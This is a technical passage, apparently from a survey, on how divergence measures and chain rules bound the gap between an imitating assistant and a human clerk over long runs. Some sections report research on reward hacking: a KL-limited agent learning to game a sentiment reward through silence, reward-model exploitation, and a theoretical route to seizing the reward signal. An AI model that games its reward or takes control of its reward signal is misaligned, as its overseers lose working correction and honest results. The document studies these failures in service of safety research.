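A Hellinger guarantee does not by itself give a KL guarantee. *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm* (2026) gives the exact condition under which KL is at most a constant times the squared Hellinger distance. Outcomes more than four times as probable under the first distribution as under the second must contribute little to the KL. For KL(imitator‖human), those outcomes are the trajectories that the assistant produces more than four times as often as the clerk. Someone worried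 about rare disasters would already have to know that these trajectories contribute little, which is what they wanted to find out. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda bound KL(imitator‖human), but for an imitator that keeps asking the human for help when it is unsure.

### Bounds on the likelihood ratio

Even in its more protective direction, KL falls well short of keeping the assistant's probability in proportion to the clerk's. Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a simple formula that shows how slowly the limit falls:

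$$q\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{imitator}\,\|\,\text{human})+\ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}$$

For the one-in-a-million event and 0.1 nats, this gives 0.057, about five times the exact limit. Because the denominator contains a logarithm, reducing the clerk's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion only halves the formula's limit.

The bound q ≤ C·p holds for every event exactly when Q(τ) ≤ C·P(τ) for every trajectory τ. The condition is necessary because a single trajectory is an event, and sufficient because we can add up the inequalities over the trajectories in B. Unlike a TV bound, this bound also covers unbounded losses. If losses are never negative, the assistant's expected loss is at most C times the clerk's.

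A bound on the chi-squared divergence is stronger than a KL bound but weaker than a strict ratio bound. The divergence averages the squared relative difference (Q/P − 1)² over the clerk's trajectories, so large ratios weigh heavily. Considering only whether B happened gives q ≤ p + √(χ²·p(1 − p)). The table compares the highest probability the assistant can give to an event under each kind of bound.

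| Bound | Clerk: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsker, KL of 0.1 in either direction | 0.225 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| Squared Hellinger distance of 0.1 | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| KL(human‖imitator) of 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| KL(imitator‖human) of 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.012 | 0.0047 | 0 |
| Chi-squared(imitator‖human) of 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.0003 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |
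| Likelihood ratio of at most 10 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹¹ | 0 |

The rows aren't equally strict. A chi-squared divergence of 0.1 in this direction implies a KL below 0.1, but an imitator with a KL well below 0.1 may still have a chi-squared divergence above 0.1.

Quantilizers are proposed AI systems that satisfy a ratio bound by design. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes Jessica Taylor's 0.1-quantilizer, which ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top 10% of a trusted distribution, such as one of human actions. No action can become more than ten times as likely as under that distribution, so the expected cost is at most ten times as high. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) restates Taylor's result that no other strategy offers a better guarantee when the unmodelled part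 of the objective can do unlimited harm but only limited good. He adds that if a strategy ever takes an action absent from the human distribution, some objective consistent with the demonstrations makes its performance arbitrarily bad.

If a system picks from the top 10% separately at each of H steps, the factor for the whole run is bounded only by 10^H, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Carey instead applied quantilization to whole episodes of three simulated tasks, training on the best-scoring fraction of human runs. The quantilizers beat systems that maximised the flawed score, but in two of the three tasks they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Carey also points out that a trained quantilizer only approximates the ideal one, and the guarantee holds only for the ideal one. Learning to imitate the top 10% of human runs is another imitation problem,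 with the same gap between what training controls and what a ratio bound requires.

A looser requirement may be more realistic. Sason studies a family of divergences, one for each factor γ ≥ 1. Applied to the assistant and the clerk, each measures the largest value of Q(B) − γP(B) over all events B. With γ = 1 this is TV. If the divergence for γ = 10 is 10⁻⁷, the assistant's probability of any event is at most ten times the clerk's plus one in ten million. The assistant's probability of making the one-in-a-million transfer is then at most about one in a hundred thousand.

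### Optimising an imitator

Developers often train an imitator further by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to earn a higher score. They subtract a penalty for KL(optimised‖imitator) from that score to keep the model close to the imitator. This would be the protective direction if the penalty used the human in place of the imitator. Whether staying close to the imitator also keeps the model close to the human depends on how closeness is measured.

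TV bounds can be added together. For any event, the gap in probability between the optimised policy and the human is at most the gap between the optimised policy and the imitator plus the gap between the imitator and the human. This is the triangle inequality, which the unsquared Hellinger distance also obeys. Ratio bounds can be multiplied together. KL has no such rule, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. For example, if optimisation leaves the coin-tossing assistant unchanged, KL(optimised‖imitator) is zero and KL(human‖imitator) is 0.01, yet KL(optimised‖human) is infinite.

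The same thing happens with finite numbers. A policy that makes an event B certain, but otherwise follows the imitator, has a KL divergence of ln(1/Q(B)) nats from the imitator. If the policy followed the clerk instead, making the transfer of the reserves certain would put it ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, from the clerk. But an imitator within 0.1 nats of the clerk, in the direction that training controls, may give the transfer a probability of 0.095. Making the transfer certain then requires a divergence of only 2.4 nats from the imitator.

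Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that an ideal learner has this weakness in a severe form. Their imitator is a Bayesian mixture of all computable models of the human, with more weight on shorter programs. Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first request in Welsh. Every model in the mixture has a variant that behaves identently until E occurs and then pursues maximal reward. The variant's program is longer only because it must also describe E, the reward and a target level. If that takes Δ extra bits, the variant starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. It keeps that share until E occurs, because the two models make the same predictions until then. When E occurs, the imitator therefore gives at least that much probability to pure reward-seeking, and an optimiser can switch to it with a KL increase of about Δ bits, even if the human would never act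 that way.

This quantity does not depend directly on the amount of training data or the length of the run. More data makes simple unprecedented events scarcer, but the complexity of the simplest one that has yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The result matters for safety if near-maximal reward is bad for people, for example when the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue for that premise separately.

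Limiting total variation distance (TV) doesn't solve the problem either, even though TV satisfies the triangle inequality. Under such a limit, provably, only reward-maximising actions gain probability, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the human. A limit on KL from a perfect copy would at least rule out anything the human never does.

Their experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model, as the imitator. The trained agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation of 256 tokens (fragments of words), Mixtral wrote the student's, and a second model rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. A hard limit kept the agent's total KL from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agents learned to say nothing, since an empty answer from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. They used most of the allowed KL in the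 first few turns, after which Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added little KL. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. A language model acting as judge preferred Mixtral's own teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues note that e^10 is about 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence, and infer that the agent is more than 10 nats from the human data. They guessed this frequency rather than measuring it. The arithmetic also assumes that the agent is silent in every run, but the 10-nat agents were only moderately successful at staying silent, so human silence would have to be even rarer than one in 22,000 for the inference to hold. The experiment supports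 the central mechanism, in which a small KL divergence early on moves an imitator into a simple pattern that people seldom show. It doesn't test whether reward-maximising policies are simple in general, as the theorem requires.

The proposed remedy is a one-sided bound on the ratio of the imitator's action probabilities to the human's. A pessimistic imitator assigns each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns. The remaining probability goes to asking the human for help. If the true model is among the leading ones, the imitator is never more likely than the human to take a given action. Any policy within a given KL of the imitator is then within the same KL of the human. When Cohen, Bengio and colleagues proposed this imitator, nobody yet knew how to compute it at scale, and in some situations it might only be able to ask for help.

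### Replies and later work

In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the plan works only until someone wants a system to do what people cannot. The commenter argues that a reward for curing malaria still makes sense when the steps towards the cure are unlike anything a human would try. The paper acknowledges that its method could limit superhuman performance. Another commenter likens the silent teacher to the altered images that fool image classifiers, and suggests penalising KL on summaries of the text as well as the text itself. By the data-processing inequality, a summary's KL cannot exceed that of the full text, so a limit on the summary's KL would add a constraint only if it were stricter than the limit on the full text.

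Even if the base model copied the human perfectly, a KL penalty might not stop a policy from exploiting errors in its reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this problem for heavy-tailed errors, meaning that huge errors are rare but more common than in an exponential distribution. Raising an outcome's probability from p to q adds roughly q·ln(1/p) nats of KL. If the error on ever rarer outcomes grows faster than ln(1/p), a policy can get arbitrarily high reward with a tiny q and almost no KL, while providing no more real benefit than the base model. The reward models measured in the paper appeared to have light tails, for which the problem does not arise. One response is to use a penalty that grows faster with the ratio q/p. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares penalties in five environments and finds that chi-squared often prevents this kind of exploitation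 better than KL.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) replaces the KL penalty with a reward model built to underrate unfamiliar answers. Training without the penalty did much worse than training with it when the reward model was ordinary. With the pessimistic model, the penalty was unnecessary, and training found a good policy far from the reference model. Moving far from an imitator is therefore not harmful in itself, but the outcome then depends on the reward model's errors.

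The conference version of the paper, by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), still describes all cutting-edge language models as KL-regularised to a predictive base model, but practice has become more varied. Lambert's course on training language models (*Lecture 10*) teaches different best practices for regularisation when the reward comes from checkable answers, and *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), which adapts models to medicine, omits the KL penalty from its main experiments. Without a penalty or a hard limit, the training objective doesn't bound how far the optimised policy moves from the imitator, let alone from the human.

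## How per-step divergences add up over a trajectory

A company can use a log of the clerk's work to compare action probabilities one step at a time, but guarantees about events depend on the distance between whole trajectory distributions. Total variation distance (TV), KL divergence and squared Hellinger distance each have a chain rule connecting the per-step values to the trajectory-level value, and the three rules differ in how fast the total grows with the horizon H.

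### Handing over the desk one step at a time

Let π\* be the clerk's policy and π̂ the assistant's, with trajectory distributions P and Q as before. The chain rule for TV is an inequality:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{h_t\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid h_t),\hat\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

The subscript h_t ~ P means that the average runs over the histories that the clerk's own runs produce.

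The proof uses a relay in which the clerk handles the first k requests and the assistant handles the rest. Let R_k be the resulting trajectory distribution, so that R_H is P and R_0 is Q. The relays R_k and R_(k−1) differ only in who handles request k. The clerk handles every earlier request in both relays, so the history before request k has the same distribution. The assistant handles every later request, so by the data-processing inequality those steps cannot increase the distance. The TV between the two relays is therefore the gap between the two action distributions at step k, averaged over the clerk's histories. By the triangle inequality, the TV between P and Q is at most the sum of these H average gaps.

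The sum leaves out histories that only the assistant could produce, even though a deployed assistant may spend most of its time in them. The bound still holds without them, which we can show with a coupling that generates the two runs together. If the coupling makes the two actions agree as often as possible at each step, the runs share a history until their first disagreement, and the clerk could have produced that history. Once they disagree, the bound counts the whole run as different, so nothing the assistant does later can raise the TV further.

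The relay also works in the other order, with the assistant starting and the clerk taking over. The proof is the same, except that the average is over the assistant's histories. Both bounds hold, so a company may use the smaller one. Only the bound that averages over the clerk's histories can be estimated from the log, because the other requires asking the clerk what to do in situations the assistant created.

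In either order, each step compares two policies given the same history, so the chain rule's per-step terms reveal the imitator that slips on all hundred steps or on none. On the human's histories, the imitator's action distribution differs from the human's by 0.99 after a slip and by 0.01 otherwise. From the second step on, the difference averages about 0.02 per step.

Replacing the average with the largest gap over all possible histories would make the bound much weaker. Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning face the same choice when they limit how far a new policy may move from the one that generated the training text. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives bounds of both kinds and finds the one based on the average tighter for long responses. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues,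 2025) uses the largest gap. It shows that the classical error bounds grow with the square of the response length and become vacuous for long tasks, and it derives replacements that grow with the length to the power 3/2 or linearly with the length. The largest gap has another drawback for an imitator, because it may occur after a history so rare that no log contains it.

### KL adds up exactly

The clerk and the assistant share the environment's factors in the probability of a trajectory, so these cancel in the likelihood ratio:

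$$\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\ln\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid h_t)}{\hat\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

Averaging both sides over the clerk's runs gives the chain rule for KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{imitator})=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{h_t\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

This is an equality, and it holds however the steps depend on each other. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) uses it for programs that generate text one token at a time.

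The per-step divergences are averaged over histories drawn from the distribution named first. For KL(imitator‖human), these are the assistant's histories, which a log of the clerk's work does not contain. A company therefore cannot estimate this direction from its log, even though it protects better against rare disasters.

*VeriCache* (Yao, Shen et al., 2026) measured such a sum for a language model and the same model with a compressed key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from the text so far. With fourfold compression, the KL was about 0.023 nats per token, so the compressed model typically gave the original's next token about 98% of the probability the original gave it. After 250 tokens, the total was about 6 nats, so the compressed model typically gave the original's whole output about 1/400 of its original probability.

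On a coding task with the same compression method, a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words stayed above 75% of its value without compression, but the share of outputs in a valid format fell to nearly zero. Small differences at each token had added up to cause this drop, because a valid format depends on the entire output.

### Squared Hellinger distance adds up to a constant

The squared Hellinger distance, written H²(P,Q) and unrelated to the horizon H, also has an exact chain rule, but with unusual weights:

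$$H^2(P,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{h_t}\sqrt{P(h_t)\,Q(h_t)}\;H^2\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid h_t),\hat\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)$$

The squared Hellinger distance at each step is weighted by the geometric mean of the preceding history's probabilities under the clerk and the assistant. This follows from splitting a run into an earlier part x and a next item y, and summing √(PQ) over both. For a given x, the sum over y equals √(P(x)Q(x)), which is the weight, times 1 minus half the squared distance between the two distributions of y given x. Environment steps add nothing because the environment responds to a given history with the same probabilities in both cases.

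The geometric mean is at most the ordinary mean, so the trajectory distance is at most half the sum over the clerk's histories plus half the sum over the assistant's. A company with only the clerk's log needs a bound without the second half. Such a bound is hard to prove because the assistant may reach some histories far more often than the clerk does. A theorem by T. S. Jayram limits the effect of these histories. *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (2024) uses it to show that the squared Hellinger distance is at most a fixed constant times the sum over the clerk's histories alone, which removes a logarithmic factor from an earlier result. *Near-Optimal Regret for Semi-Bandit Learning of Monotone Stochastic Problems* (2026) uses the same theorem because it still applies when each decision depends on everything before it.

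The reverse comparison is much looser. A lemma in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) implies that the divergence at any single step, averaged over the clerk's histories, is at most four times the trajectory distance. The sum of these averages over all steps can still be about H times that distance, for example when all the errors fall in the same few runs.

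### A thousand steps and one expected error

Suppose the clerk always takes the same action after a given history, each run has 1,000 steps, and the assistant errs on 0.1% of its steps. The assistant then makes one error per run on average, no matter how the errors are arranged.

Because the clerk never varies, the total variation distance equals the probability that the assistant errs at least once in a run. "At least one error" is the event on which the two differ most in probability, because a run with an error is impossible under the clerk, and a run without one is no more likely under the assistant than under the clerk.

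| Arrangement of the errors | TV | Probability that all 1,000 steps go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.63 | 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ |
| All in one run in a thousand | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Exactly one in every run | 1 | 0 |

The first figure is 1 − 0.999^1000. The second row could arise if suppliers used a new invoice form throughout one quarter in a thousand and the assistant got every step wrong in those quarters. Correlation makes deviation rarer here, but much worse when it happens. The TV bound covers both arrangements, but a company that can absorb a few scattered errors and not a ruined quarter should prefer the independent errors, even though their TV is 632 times as large.

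The per-step TVs, averaged over the assistant's own histories, add up to 1 in all three rows. This sum is always an upper bound on the true TV, but it equals the true TV only when no run contains more than one error. The errors are then spread over as many runs as possible, which maximizes the TV.

What triggers the errors also matters. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin before the first request and, with probability 0.001, gets everything wrong from then on. The TV is again 0.001. On the clerk's histories, the two policies differ only at the first step, because a correctly handled first request shows that the coin toss did not trigger the errors. The average gap measured on the log would be one in a million per step, while an auditor who watched the deployed assistant would count errors on one step in a thousand. Both figures are correct, but they are measured on different histories. With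 the new invoice form, the trigger is part of the environment, so it also appears in the clerk's histories and both measurements are one in a thousand.

The KL sum can overstate the distance even more. If the assistant assigns 1% probability to the clerk's action at each step with the new form, KL(human‖imitator) is 0.001 × 1,000 × ln 100, or 4.6 nats, while the TV is still about 0.001. If it assigns zero probability to the clerk's action at those steps, the KL is infinite.

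### A slight preference, repeated

Now suppose that at every step the clerk picks option A with probability 0.50 and the assistant picks it with probability 0.51, both regardless of the history. The per-step TV is 0.01, ten times as large as in the previous example.

| | H = 100 | H = 1,000 | H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True TV | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Bound from the Hellinger distance | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
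| Bound from KL (Pinsker's inequality) | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Sum of per-step TVs | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The sum of per-step TVs gives no useful bound in any column. The KL per step is about 0.0002 nats, which adds up to 0.02, 0.2 and 2 nats, and Pinsker's inequality converts these totals to the TV bounds shown. The Hellinger row uses the standard inequality TV ≤ H(P,Q)·√(1 − H²(P,Q)/4) and stays informative for longer trajectories.

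The true distance grows roughly with the square root of the horizon H because random variation makes the assistant's preference for A hard to detect. A judge trying to tell the assistant from the clerk can do no better than count how often A appears in a run. After 100 steps, the assistant's expected count is 1 higher than the clerk's, but the count typically varies by about 5 either way. After 10,000 steps, the expected difference is 100 and the spread is only 50. The difference grows in proportion to H and the spread in proportion to √H, so their ratio grows in proportion to √H.

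If the clerk never varies, an error can't be mistaken for chance variation, so a single one shows that the imitator produced the trajectory. Each additional step adds about the same probability of such an error, so the TV at first grows in proportion to H.

*On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) proves that, for independent steps, the trajectory TV is at least about 0.18 times the smaller of 1 and the square root of the sum of squared per-step TVs, and at most the sum of the per-step TVs. The trajectory TV can grow at either rate with the same per-step TVs. If each of 1,000 steps has a TV of 0.001, the trajectory TV is 0.63 when the human never errs, but at most 0.032 when the human and the imitator choose an option with probabilities 0.4995 and 0.5005, respectively. A formula that uses only the per-step TVs gives the same result for both cases.

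KL and the squared Hellinger distance can distinguish a rare new error from a small shift between common actions, because both measure a difference relative to how common the action is. The squared Hellinger distance per step is about 0.001 when the imitator makes an error 0.1% of the time that the clerk never makes, but only about 0.0001 when the imitator chooses A 51% of the time instead of 50%.

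Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a formula that shows where the growth changes. If the human takes an action with probability p at every step and the imitator with probability q, then up to constant factors

$$\mathrm{TV}\approx\min\Big\{1,\;H|p-q|,\;\frac{\sqrt{H}\,|p-q|}{\sqrt{(p+q)(2-p-q)}}\Big\}$$

The second term is smaller when the run is so short that the action will probably not occur in it. The TV grows in proportion to H over such short runs, and in proportion to √H over longer ones. For an action that the human takes once in a million steps and the imitator twice, the change comes at roughly 170,000 steps. The √H growth therefore applies to everyday choices, while for disasters a careful planner should expect the added risk to grow in proportion to the length of the run.

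### The bound of Ross and Bagnell

The best-known result on error growth in imitation learning comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, and let J now stand for the expected total cost of a run. If the imitator's choice differs from the human's with average probability ε on the situations that the human encounters, then

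$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+H^2\varepsilon$$

The H²ε bound follows from two earlier steps. The chain rule bounds the trajectory TV by Hε. The total loss of a run lies between 0 and H, and an expected loss rises by at most its range times the TV, so the increase is at most H × Hε = H²ε. One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the policy can deviate, and the other from the loss a deviation can cause over the rest of the run. If the total loss per run has a ceiling that does not depend on H, that ceiling replaces the second factor.

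With ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000, the H²ε bound allows an extra cost of 1,000, which is the maximum possible, so it is informative only when ε is below 1/H. Some imitators do reach the bound. Suppose the human's runs cost nothing, and an imitator errs only at the first step, with probability Hε, but that error makes every step cost 1. Its average error rate on the human's histories is ε, and its expected cost is H²ε.

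*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a less contrived case, due to Kääriäinen, in which a system predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The formula for the expected number of mistakes matches a pattern in which one error puts all later outputs out of phase until another error puts them back. If the system has an error rate of 0.1% on correct inputs, running it on its own outputs leads to about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps and about 284 in 1,000. With correct inputs at every step, we would expect 0.1 and 1.

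Most tasks are more forgiving. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that a single wrong action can add to the expected remaining cost if the human takes over right after it. They then prove

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uH\varepsilon$$

If the human could repair any error within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only linearly in H. If some errors can't be repaired, u can be as large as H, and the bound is quadratic again. Their proof uses the relay with the assistant first and the human second, so ε is now the error rate on the assistant's own histories. Their training method, DAgger, collects such histories by letting the current imitator act and recording what the human would have done.

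*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) extends this analysis to text generation, where the model continues its own text rather than a human's. It places the total loss from errors between Hε, if they do not accumulate, and H²ε, in the worst case. The loss from the clerk's assistant's errors could fall anywhere in that range. A wrong address that the customer corrects right away affects only one step, but a supplier account closed by mistake may disrupt work for the rest of the quarter.

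### Must long outputs fail?

In a well-known argument, LeCun (2024), an AI researcher then at Meta, draws a much stronger conclusion from similar arithmetic. His lecture slides cover autoregressive language models, which write one token at a time. He argues that if each token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers with probability e, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. This probability falls exponentially towards zero as n grows, and LeCun concludes that the problem is not fixable "without a major redesign". According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he repeated this conclusion in September 2025.

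Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens, and at 0.1% about every 700. Miranda disputes the underlying error model, which assumes that errors occur at a constant rate, are independent and can never be undone.

If the chance of a fatal token is at least e after every correct beginning, the probability of success over n tokens is at most (1 − e)^n, whether or not the errors are independent, because each factor is a probability given the text so far. An average error rate of e does not imply this bound. In the example of the new invoice form, the average is 0.1% and 99.9% of runs contain no error, whereas the formula gives 37%. The argument therefore requires a minimum error rate that applies after every correct beginning and does not shrink as outputs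 get longer. The formula assumes this minimum without justification.

The definition of an error matters more. A commenter on LessWrong's *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model reasoning in writing can write a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so the probability of failure can fall as the text grows. Under LeCun's definition, a slip that the model can still correct does not take the text outside the set of correct answers. The power formula is therefore wrong if e is the rate of visible slips. If e counts only irreparable errors, it may be far smaller than the slip rate suggests.

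Miranda proposes a simple alternative in which a run alternates between being on track and off track. If an on-track run has a 0.1% chance of going off track at each step, and an off-track run has a 10% chance of returning, the run spends about 1% of its time off track, regardless of its length. The post presents this as a hypothesis to test on systems that check their own work, for example with a proof checker, and reports no measurements.

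Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens carry little risk. They cite evidence that only 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context, and they give these k key tokens one error rate and all the others a much lower one:

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If 90 of a text's 1,000 tokens are key, and the error rate is 1% on those and zero on the rest, the probability of success is about 40%. The uniform formula gives 0.004%. Arbuzov and colleagues conclude that reliability stops falling if the number of key decisions stops growing with length. For this to hold, the error rate on ordinary tokens must approach zero fast enough for its sum over the whole text to stay finite, which is a stronger condition than they state. If the rate falls as 1/t at token t, the probability of success still declines as a power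 of the length. They acknowledge that their model synthesizes other studies and that nobody has measured its three quantities together on one benchmark.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) relates error growth to how strongly different parts of the output depend on each other. The accumulated error has an upper bound when each part depends only on its neighbours, which Majumdar considers typical of code, and a lower bound when dependence spans the whole text. A perfect checker that intervenes at intervals reduces the accumulated error.

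The exponential law often holds for closeness to the human, though it fails as a general prediction about success. When steps are independent and differ by a fixed amount, the overlap between the two trajectory distributions, 1 − TV, shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Avital and colleagues give an inequality that implies this. For the assistant that picks A 51% of the time, the overlap after H steps is at most 0.99995^H, which is under 1% at 100,000 steps. That assistant may still do the job perfectly well. Recovering from an error doesn't restore closeness to the human. If the clerk never makes a certain slip, a record that contains the slip and its correction must have come from the assistant.

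Rohatgi and colleagues prove a milder kind of error growth. When no model in the class matches the human, next-token prediction can fall short of the best available model by a factor that increases with H, though not exponentially.

### A budget for a million steps

We can also use the chain rules to work backwards from a desired trajectory distance to how much each step may contribute. For example, a company might want a total variation (TV) distance of at most 0.01 over a million steps, such as a million tokens of an assistant's output.

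With the TV chain rule, the per-step TVs can total at most 0.01, an average of 10⁻⁸ per step. With KL, the per-step divergences must total at most 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002 nats to give the same bound by Pinsker's inequality, an average of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per step.

The KL budget is the smaller number, but it is looser than the TV budget for everyday choices. If the human picks A half the time, a KL of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats allows the imitator to pick it with probability 0.50001, while the TV budget allows only 0.50000001. The KL budget is stricter for an error that the human never makes. It permits an error rate of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, one-fiftieth of the rate the TV budget permits.

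This loss is avoidable where the human's action is always predictable. The TV is then the probability of a deviation. Because the human never deviates, the KL limits this probability directly to 1 − e^(−KL), which is about the KL itself when the KL is small. A total KL of 0.01 nats is enough, or again about 10⁻⁸ per step.

Current systems that were not designed to meet such figures are far from meeting them. Yao and colleagues measured a difference of 0.023 nats per token between a compressed model and its original, about a hundred million times the KL budget. The divergence at a single token would exceed the allowance for the entire million tokens. The compressed model's makers accepted some inaccuracy for speed, but the comparison was between two versions of the same model, which share far more than a person and an imitator do.

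Only the total counts, so a designer need not divide the budget evenly. If an imitator matched the human exactly on routine steps and a run contained a thousand difficult decisions, each of those decisions could have a TV of 10⁻⁵. This would help if divergence is as concentrated as Arbuzov and colleagues suggest errors are. But the match on routine steps would have to be extremely close, because a TV of just 10⁻⁸ on each of the other 999,000 steps would use up nearly the whole budget.

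Checking the budget takes a lot of data, even in the easiest case, where the human's every action is predictable. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a hundred contains a deviation, an auditor needs about 300 complete runs with no deviations, or 300 million steps at a million steps each. The auditor has to count runs rather than steps because steps from the same run may share a cause. When the human's choices vary, the auditor can't identify a deviation from any single step and would have to estimate probabilities to many decimal places.

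Staying within the per-step figures is sufficient to meet the target but not necessary, since a policy whose errors fall in the same trajectories can meet it with much higher per-step error rates. A training guarantee can also bound the trajectory distance directly, without limiting each step, as Foster and colleagues' does for log-loss behaviour cloning.

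## What can be learned when the model class contains the human

A company that trains an assistant on a clerk's log can bound the distance between the assistant's and the clerk's trajectory distributions if realizability holds, meaning that the clerk's exact policy is one of the candidates the training procedure searched. The bound depends only on the number of quarters recorded and the number of candidate policies. The company knows both numbers, though it doesn't know the distance itself or the per-step divergences behind it.

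### Maximum likelihood over whole runs

Log-loss behaviour cloning scores each candidate policy one logged action at a time, yet it fits whole trajectories. Customers, suppliers and the payment system contribute the same factors to a trajectory's probability under every candidate, so the policy that gives the logged actions the highest likelihood also makes the complete recorded quarters most probable. Foster and colleagues base their analysis on this equivalence. The company can fit a distribution over trajectories without modelling its customers, and the standard theory of maximum likelihood applies, with each complete run as one data point.

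### A guarantee without the horizon

Let Π be a finite class of |Π| policies that includes the clerk's, and let the log contain n independent runs. Foster and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$H^2(P,Q)\le\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where P and Q are the trajectory distributions of the clerk and of the trained assistant. The horizon H does not appear on the right, and the clerk's choices may vary from day to day.

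The proof compares the clerk's own policy, with trajectory distribution P, to a wrong candidate with distribution Q. When the clerk produces a run τ, the expected value of √(Q(τ)/P(τ)) is the sum of √(P(τ)Q(τ)) over all trajectories, which equals 1 − H²(P,Q)/2. These expectations multiply over n independent runs, so the expected square root of the likelihood ratio for the whole log is at most e^(−nH²(P,Q)/2). The candidate can assign the log at least as high a likelihood as the clerk's policy does only if that square root is at least 1, and by Markov's inequality the probability of this is no larger than the expectation. The sum of these probabilities over all candidates further from P than the bound is at most δ.

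The runs must be independent of each other, but the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way. Realizability matters because it means the model class includes the clerk's own policy, so the maximum-likelihood policy must have a likelihood at least as high as the clerk's.

The chain rules still hold, so a fixed divergence at every step adds up to a larger trajectory distance as runs get longer. But longer runs also contain more evidence against a policy that diverges at every step. For example, if the clerk picks option A 50% of the time and a candidate picks it 51% of the time, the probability that the candidate fits the log better than the clerk's policy is below one in a million after about 276,000 logged steps. That takes 276 runs of 1,000 steps, but only 28 runs of 10,000.

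Longer runs don't help with errors that share a trigger. If the assistant misreads a new invoice form, a longer quarter with the form just repeats the same evidence, and a quarter without the form provides none. Only more quarters help, which is why the bound divides by the number of runs, not the number of steps.

The classical analysis, which goes back to Ross and Bagnell, has an extra factor of H. It bounds the error rate per step by about ln(|Π|/δ)/n, then multiplies by H to cover the whole run. Foster and colleagues point out that both steps are tight on their own. But their worst cases differ, since the per-step rate reaches its limit when the errors bunch together in a few runs, and multiplying by H is accurate when they are spread over many. For a clerk who never varies, and a loss of up to 1 per step, the new bound on the extra loss grows with H, whereas the old one grows with H².

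Counting wrong predictions works as well as log loss if training reaches zero errors and the clerk and every candidate policy always respond the same way to the same situation. In that case, a policy with no errors on any logged step has no errors on any logged run. If training stops short of zero errors, the factor of H returns for counting wrong predictions, while the log-loss guarantee weakens only in proportion to the shortfall in training. Part of this advantage comes from the units, though, because Foster and colleagues measure the log-loss shortfall per run and the shortfall in wrong predictions per step.

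### When the class grows with the horizon

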